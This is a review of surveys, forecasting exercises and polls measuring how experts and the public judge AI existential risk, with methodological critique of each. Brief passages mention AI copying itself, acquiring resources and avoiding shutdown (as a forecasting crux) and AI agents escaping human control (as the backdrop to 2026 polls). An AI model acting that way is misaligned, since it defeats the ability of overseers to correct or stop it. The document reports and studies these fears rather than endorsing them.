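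Stronger evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation comes from a project in which skeptics spent weeks examining the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

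All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered only human extinction or a collapse of the world's population or economy lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

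The median skeptic participated for 80 hours and barely changed their estimate of AI risk, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap between their estimates.

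These results are weak evidence of how opinion is distributed among experts, because the organizers deliberately recruited from the extremes. The skeptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the organizers chose concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Anyone who firmly put the risk at around 5% had little chance of taking part. People recruited for strong disagreement may also be harder to persuade than a typical researcher who has thought little about the subject. Even so, by the end the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, though estimates in the concerned group ranged up to 55%.

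### What the two sides disagree about

People who disagree about AI risk may want different things, or they may want the same things and expect different futures. Koçak and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by analyzing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They treat an opinion as a conclusion that rests on premises of five types:

- Facts concern what is or was true.
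- Forecasts concern what will be true.
- Causal beliefs concern what leads to what.
- Definitions concern what a term covers.
- Evaluations concern what is good or bad.

The distinction matters in practice because events can settle a disagreement about a forecast and research can narrow one about causes, but a disagreement about values may need negotiation.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately at each stage, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarized each guest's views on AI, then split the summaries into premises and conclusions. This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, most of them from people who had never debated each other.

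The models judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs. They then identified the premises on which the two arguments differed. If settling one disagreement would also settle another, they counted only the first as a root. Causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%, although together they made up only 39% of all premises. Facts made up 39% of premises but 19% of roots, and evaluations made up 17% of premises but 11% of roots.

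Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. The analysis found that both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether countermeasures would work, as they usually have for past technologies, against a disaster that allows no second chance.

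The tool view is one of many reasons for optimism. Koçak and colleagues cataloged 38 causal arguments on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side. Six optimistic chains of reasoning included the argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, rather than evolution, design it. Ten included the argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Someone who holds the second view could accept that a superintelligent AI would have its own drives and still not worry about it for now.

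The reliability of these percentages depends partly on the podcast. Its guests include investors such as Marc Andreessen as well as AI researchers, and their conversations tend to focus on scientific and technological arguments. Fridman also asks about values, but guests may still argue mostly about mechanisms and leave their values unstated. The models did attempt to infer unstated premises, and 42.5% of the evaluations they recorded were implied rather than stated.

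The method can also detect disputes over values when they are prominent. In arguments about AI's effect on human relationships, a third of the disagreements were about values. That debate was small, though, and chance could explain why the share was higher than expected.

Using language models as coders adds another uncertainty. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked the chains against summaries written by the models, and they did not review the later stages, where the models classified disagreements as being about values or forecasts. In the existential-risk debate, the two models independently placed the disagreement at the same point in 60% of cases. When they found the same disagreement, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Errors on that scale would change the percentages, but probably not enough for values to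 overtake causes and forecasts, which together make up two-thirds of the roots.

A more serious limitation is that the method excludes differences of emphasis. It used models to find conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. "AI could cause extinction" and "present harms deserve more attention" are compatible, so an argument between people who hold these views would not count as a disagreement, even though this was the main quarrel of 2023. The finding that values matter little applies much more to disputes about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than to disputes about what researchers should work on first.

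Rosenberg and colleagues also list different long-term expectations as a main cause of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon that would become dangerous. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

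The skeptics put the chance of at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in human well-being. Skeptics did not see their lower estimates for this century as a reason to relax. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The skeptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of harmful behavior or lethal technology,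 whereas the concerned group's top questions were about progress in alignment research, so news that changes one group's views may not change the other's.

These forecasts reflected different habits of reasoning. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and its members gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The five premise types include no separate category for this kind of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and classified the few cases they had to resolve by hand as evaluative.

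The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so past accuracy does not yet favor either group's way of thinking.

### Whether safety and ethics researchers work apart

The dispute over priorities may be reflected in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within either AI safety or AI ethics, though half of the repeat authors in their data had keywords from both. They also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate two researchers, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's other co-authors are two.

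Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected. If the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random across the same network, the figure would have been 21.5%, so the two groups are somewhat separated. But pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely than safety–ethics pairs to be connected within five steps, at 15.0%. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for same-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

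Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from very prolific co-authors, who would connect almost any two groups in the network.

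It is also unclear how many of the safety researchers work on catastrophic risk. Only one of the eight headings in the study's list of safety keywords covers catastrophic and existential outcomes. The others include terms like "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "human feedback". Under this list, a method for making a chatbot less likely to produce harmful text counts as safety research, although many people would call such text a present harm. The study comes closer to comparing technical work on AI behavior with work on fairness and accountability than to comparing extinction researchers with their critics.

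Roytburg and Miller suggest two causes for the separation. Ethics researchers object that extinction scenarios draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and engineers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Both complaints exist, but the study did not test whether they influence anyone's choice of co-author. Specialization could produce much of the same pattern, since people tend to write with colleagues who use the same methods. Comparing these fields with two neighboring fields whose researchers are not in dispute would help to separate the explanations.

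### What researchers think their peers believe

Researchers can also overestimate how divided their field is. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinions and for predictions of what share of their peers would agree with each statement. The predictions were furthest off on scaling. Only 17% of respondents thought that existing techniques, with more data and computing power, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average prediction was 47%.

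The same researchers predicted opinion on AGI quite well. Their predictions pointed to a near-even split on whether it should be an important concern for the field, and 58% thought it should. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knew the subject was controversial.

The question's format makes that conclusion less certain. Respondents chose among five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the average uses the midpoint of each range. People who picked ranges at random would average 50%, so they would appear more mistaken the more lopsided real opinion was. Predictions about scaling varied widely, so some of that 47% probably reflects ignorance of what peers thought rather than a shared false belief. Greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy, since the 5% who felt completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

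The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, reached about 5% of eligible researchers and overrepresented Americans. It had no neutral option, which pushed undecided people to pick a side. Even then, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison, so the answers depended partly on how people pictured nuclear war.

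In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who believed most strongly in the danger from AI overestimated how high other people's long-range risk forecasts would be, according to a summary on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page. Such errors could affect what people believe as well as how they argue. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

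## How concern, probability estimates and priorities differ

A person can be concerned that AI might end humanity, think it unlikely, and still worry more about losing a job. Pollsters ask separately how concerned people are, how probable they think a catastrophe is, and where they rank it among other problems, though headlines tend to treat the answers as a single attitude. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the June 2026 poll that Jain presents, 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The two polls covered slightly different populations, but all three figures could be right even if nobody changed their mind between the polls.

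*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. A probability estimate is a thought, and concern is largely a feeling. A priority ranking is probably the closest of the three to action, since people can only give their attention to a few things. A population may split on one of these measures and agree on another, so the claim that there are two camps can look right or wrong depending on which measure a survey uses.

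### Where the 5% estimate comes from

The best-known expert estimate is a 5% chance of extinction, from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the survey's responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues.

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also received one question chosen at random from three that were more direct.

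| Outcome | Respondents | Median estimate | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
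| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% for loss of control of AI, but only 5% for AI advances in general. The first shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. However, the share of respondents answering 10% or more was similar for both questions, at 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general, a difference that could easily be chance. The medians are further apart because those shares fall on either side of 50% and people favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

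The answers were also skewed. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the question. Since the median was 5%, the upper half of respondents must have averaged at least 27%. This suggests a long tail of high estimates, which is different from a second peak, although these summary figures can't rule one out. On the question that everyone answered, 42% put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, 20% put it between 5% and 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The adversarial collaboration largely left out people in that middle range.

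Many respondents had both hopes and fears. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In the same survey, 55% of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns attributed worries about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme concern", behind inequality and bias. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be worrying because it would be disastrous or because it is likely,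 so these ratings combine severity and likelihood.

Answers about alignment research had a similar pattern. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Of these respondents, 54% said the problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. "Safety research" here meant any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so some of that support may be unrelated to extinction risk.

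The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. The 2023 answers are therefore little evidence of how researchers have reacted to the systems released since.

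### When researchers can name only one worry

Existential risk looks much less prominent when researchers are asked to name one worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They assigned each of the 3,718 written replies to up to three of about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of replies mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

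O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% figure to challenge the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers rank extinction first, but it doesn't measure how many worry about it at all. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and expects deepfakes to be widespread next year may well name deepfakes as their top concern.

The figure also depends on how finely the study divided the replies. Worries about advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) had their own categories. Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives at most 12%, or less if some replies fell into several categories. A total of 12% would match the share for malicious use alone, but a fair comparison would also merge malicious use with related categories. Nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical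 use. Some of those replies may concern catastrophic risk, since a researcher's fear of an AI-designed pandemic would probably count as malicious use.

Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. This is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because someone could see a 5% chance of extinction and expect great benefits otherwise. Whether the benefits would justify that risk is a question of values that neither survey included.

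Another finding fits poorly with a division into doomers and accelerationists. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are comparisons between groups, so the people who named those worries and the people who wanted speed may be different individuals.

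### The dispute over the extinction question

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as forecasters. In their view, demanding a probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and variety in the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* contains similar complaints from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the critic of the 2023 open letter, noted that the survey's six venues did not include the main conferences on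 AI ethics.

Dietterich objects to an assumption in the question with five outcomes. The three direct questions don't contain that assumption, and respondents gave them similar or higher probabilities, so it can't explain the 5% median on its own. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low. The Washington Examiner headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* leaves out disempowerment. In the same article, Katja Grace, who led the survey, said that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage.

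As for Mitchell's point, answers stayed much the same when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six. But none of the added venues specializes in ethics, so the comparison doesn't show how ethics researchers would have answered.

Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also found that the median answer was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers are unlikely to have produced the result.

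That check raises a different doubt, because someone who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines may type 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows", like Converse's respondents who answered without having a real opinion. If so, the agreement between people who have thought about the subject and people who haven't is less reassuring than it looks.

Strong self-selection can change survey results. The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. Before it began, their mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers. The later date and small changes to the question may explain part of the gap.

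AI Impacts also argues that its sample is better than the one O'Donovan and colleagues used, citing response rates of 15% and 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey, which was 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited. Their analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached the last one. The AI Impacts response rate is therefore about twice as high if everyone who started is counted, and about three times as high if its 14% is compared with the 4.3% in the other survey's analysis.

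The answer format has the largest known effect of any wording choice. According to AI Impacts, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the usual question. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

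AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny number would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that many respondents gave much higher answers. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but people may still make different judgments when asked for percentages than when asked for odds. AI Impacts adds that researchers have seen the effect only once and that nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers. Until someone finds out, the question format is a much larger source of uncertainty about the estimate than the sample size.

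People can also give inconsistent answers to questions that don't mention catastrophe. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, which should mean nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

### What newer expert panels estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month or so. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It gives separate estimates for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks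 by then.

| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts who agree on how dangerous each future would be could still give very different overall estimates because they disagree about the speed of progress. Different expectations about timing were also a main cause of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration.

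A single overall estimate would require the probability of each scenario, which the panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 does not provide. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explains, experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain of that prediction would also be certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The Institute first reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording.

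*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists judged 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They assumed that companies and governments would take no additional measures. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities.

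These outcomes are far less extreme than those in the other surveys. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify through its financial losses alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths, and its median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at no more than 1%. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Participants rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored people who were especially worried about those risks.

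The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Their typical expectations of harm clustered around "substantial", the middle of a five-point scale. Disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Two experts might both expect substantial harm as the most likely result, while one gives catastrophe a 2% probability and the other 40%, so their disagreement would show in a debate about extinction but not in a discussion of what will probably happen.

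All participants also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of participants chose them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in concern but twentieth in expected severity, so even specialists who had just spent months estimating harms did not choose their top concerns by severity alone.

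### What Americans told pollsters in fall 2026

Three national polls in September and October 2026 followed public warnings about AI agents that escape human control, so they may have measured opinion when people were unusually anxious. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A person can be somewhat concerned about that danger while thinking it very unlikely.

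Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. O'Donovan's researchers likewise mentioned malicious use far more often than existential risk. Because Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one danger, the 33% leaves out those who worry about autonomous AI but worry more about misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days earlier, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

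Rating every goal separately has the opposite weakness, because respondents can call everything important without giving anything up. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents did make some distinctions, since slightly less than half gave the same rating to competing with China.

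Quinnipiac did include a trade-off in one of its questions. It found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed them. This result is more convincing than if the question had asked about standards alone. Still, the 53% who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives may not see a slowdown as much of a drawback.

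When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That leaves at most 23% for the other two options. CBS News also found a preference for slowing development rather than stopping it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. AP-NORC asked people to describe the current pace, whereas Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and someone who finds the pace about right may still favor a safety check.

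In all these results, a large majority leans the same way, and the strictest option is less popular than a moderate one. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast, though about half of Republicans said so too.

AI researchers were more evenly divided than the public when Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 39%. Most answers were near the middle, with only 5% choosing "much slower" and 16% "much faster". The surveys of researchers and the public were three years apart, so comparing them directly is unreliable.

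### Whether experts and the public disagree about harms

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides a better comparison. Pew put the same questions to a probability sample of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 American AI experts between August and October. Pew drew the experts from the author and presenter lists of 21 conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied.

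| Opinion | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
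| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Experts and the public differed more about AI's benefits than about its harms, but they also disagreed about some harms. They were equally concerned about bias and almost equally concerned about false information, while the public was much more concerned about jobs. Concern about jobs is also hard to separate from views on benefits, because someone who expects AI to take their job has little reason to expect much benefit from it. The two groups largely agreed on policy. More than half of each feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

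O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 57% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, 30 points lower than among the researchers. Another question found that 36% of the public could see no positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Yet when given a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

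If opinion in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, experts and the public are about 1.1 standard deviations apart on AI's effect on the United States, 0.8 on job losses and 0.1 on inaccurate information. All three gaps are well below the two standard deviations needed for the combined distribution to have two peaks. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

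The gap also varies between surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public figure is 25 points higher. Differences in the public panels or answer options may explain more of that 25-point difference than a change of opinion between 2024 and 2026.

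Expecting a harm is different from being concerned about it. In the same survey, nearly equal shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two years earlier, Pew had found the public 20 points more likely than experts to be highly concerned about a loss of human connection. The questions and samples differ, but experts may expect much the same harm as the public and be less concerned about it.

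The public rated serious AI accidents and attacks as less likely than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62% and the median member of the public 35%. But the public was more concerned about AI in general. In Pew's survey, 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither survey compared the two groups' estimates of extinction, which is far more severe than an event that kills 50 people.

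## Groups found by sorting survey respondents

Comparisons of experts with the public use groups that researchers chose in advance. Latent class analysis and similar methods instead sort people by their pattern of answers, so they test the two-camp claim more directly. If the claim were right, these methods should consistently produce two large segments with opposite views and leave few people outside them. Surveys of the general public in the United States, Britain and Italy have produced four to six segments. That number proves little by itself, because researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing it. The number of people in segments with opposite views matters more, as does whether the segments differ in anything besides their level of worry.

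### Expecting high risks and high benefits

*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) sorted a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans, surveyed in February and March 2020, into groups. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The five benefits were a stronger economy, greater national security, better health, less bias in human decisions and help against terrorism. The five risks were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties, lost jobs and a change in what it means to be human.

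The largest of the five segments, the negative one (33.3% of the American respondents), saw the risks as outweighing the benefits. The ambivalent segment (28.5%) expected both high risks and high benefits. The tepid segment (24.0%) expected slightly more benefits than risks, the ambiguous segment (7.5%) expected moderate amounts of both, and the indifferent segment (6.6%) expected little of either. No segment expected high benefits and low risks, so the negative segment had no enthusiastic counterpart.

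Ambivalence in this sense is different from indecision. Suppose one person rates every benefit and every risk at 6, and another rates them all at 2. Subtracting risks from benefits gives both a score of zero, so a scale from "anti-AI" to "pro-AI" puts both in the middle, although the first expects AI to have large effects and the second expects small ones. Pew's standard question has the same problem, because people who are very excited and very concerned have to choose the same middle answer as people who are mildly both.

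For a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked AI scientists the same ten questions. Their views of the benefits explained less than 1% of the variation in their views of the risks. However, answers about different benefits correlated with each other, as did answers about different risks (Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 and 0.77). A single scale also assumes that people who expect more benefits expect fewer risks, so the scientists' opinions need two scales, one for benefits and one for risks.

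Some of this apparent ambivalence may come from the way people fill in questionnaires. Someone who ticks "likely" for every item ends up in the ambivalent segment, and someone who ticks "unlikely" for every item ends up in the indifferent one. Answers to Bao's other questions suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Ambivalent and skeptical scientists rated AI's risks similarly, but on a five-point question about AI worsening racial discrimination, the ambivalent averaged 3.29 and the skeptics 3.89. If the ambivalent scientists had simply tended to choose high answers, the two groups would probably have scored about the same on this question too.

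The ratings also don't show whether ambivalent people feel torn. As Bao explains, researchers can calculate ambivalence from separate ratings of good and bad, or they can ask people directly whether they feel conflicted. These studies used the first method and asked how likely good and bad outcomes were, so a scientist who calmly expects AI to improve medicine and eliminate jobs counts as ambivalent.

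*Beyond Positive or Negative*, a study of first-year business students, found a similar group. It was one of four profiles and scored high on all six measures, including AI's capabilities, the threat it posed and the students' own confidence in using it for creative work. These students later rated their employability about as highly as students who had a favorable view of AI and saw little threat. High scores on every measure could again partly reflect a habit of choosing high ratings.

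### AI scientists compared with the public

Bao invited 29,655 people at American institutions who had published AI-related papers between 2010 and 2020. In March and April 2022, 2,352 of them (8%) completed most of the survey. The segmentation used the 2,199 who said their work was related to AI and who worked outside the arts and humanities. Bao dropped two of the ten questions because they did not clearly measure either risk or benefit, and grouped the seven answer options into three levels. The five-class model had the lowest BIC and produced segments that made theoretical sense.

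Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) later published an analysis of the same survey of scientists, and O'Donovan and colleagues summarize its results. The segment sizes changed considerably.

| Expected effects of AI | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefits, low risks (positive) | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| High benefits, high risks (ambivalent) | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
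| Low benefits, high risks (skeptical) | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Moderate benefits and risks (ambiguous) | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low benefits, low risks (indifferent) | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The skeptical segment of scientists shrank by more than half between the two analyses, and the ambiguous segment tripled. One likely reason is that the dissertation sorted the scientists alone and then compared them with the segments from the earlier public study. Bao recommended that future studies sort both samples together, and the article apparently did so, since it used the same five profiles for both. Skeptical scientists in the dissertation expected somewhat more benefit to health and the economy than skeptical members of the public did, so some of them would be classified as ambiguous when sorted together with the public. The article also used latent profile analysis, which treats answers as continuous.

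The ambivalent share of scientists hardly changed, which makes it the most dependable figure in the table. In the 2025 article, ambivalence was about twice as common among scientists as among the public. The positive and skeptical segments together made up only 30% of each population. Most of that 30% was positive among scientists and skeptical among the public.

The average ratings show that the difference came more from benefits than from harms. Scientists rated a stronger economy at 5.2 out of 7, while the 2020 public sample rated it at 3.7, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Both groups averaged 4.6 on threats to personal liberties. In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts and the public were also further apart on benefits than on most harms. Bao's samples were surveyed two years apart, which makes the comparison less exact, and both predate ChatGPT.

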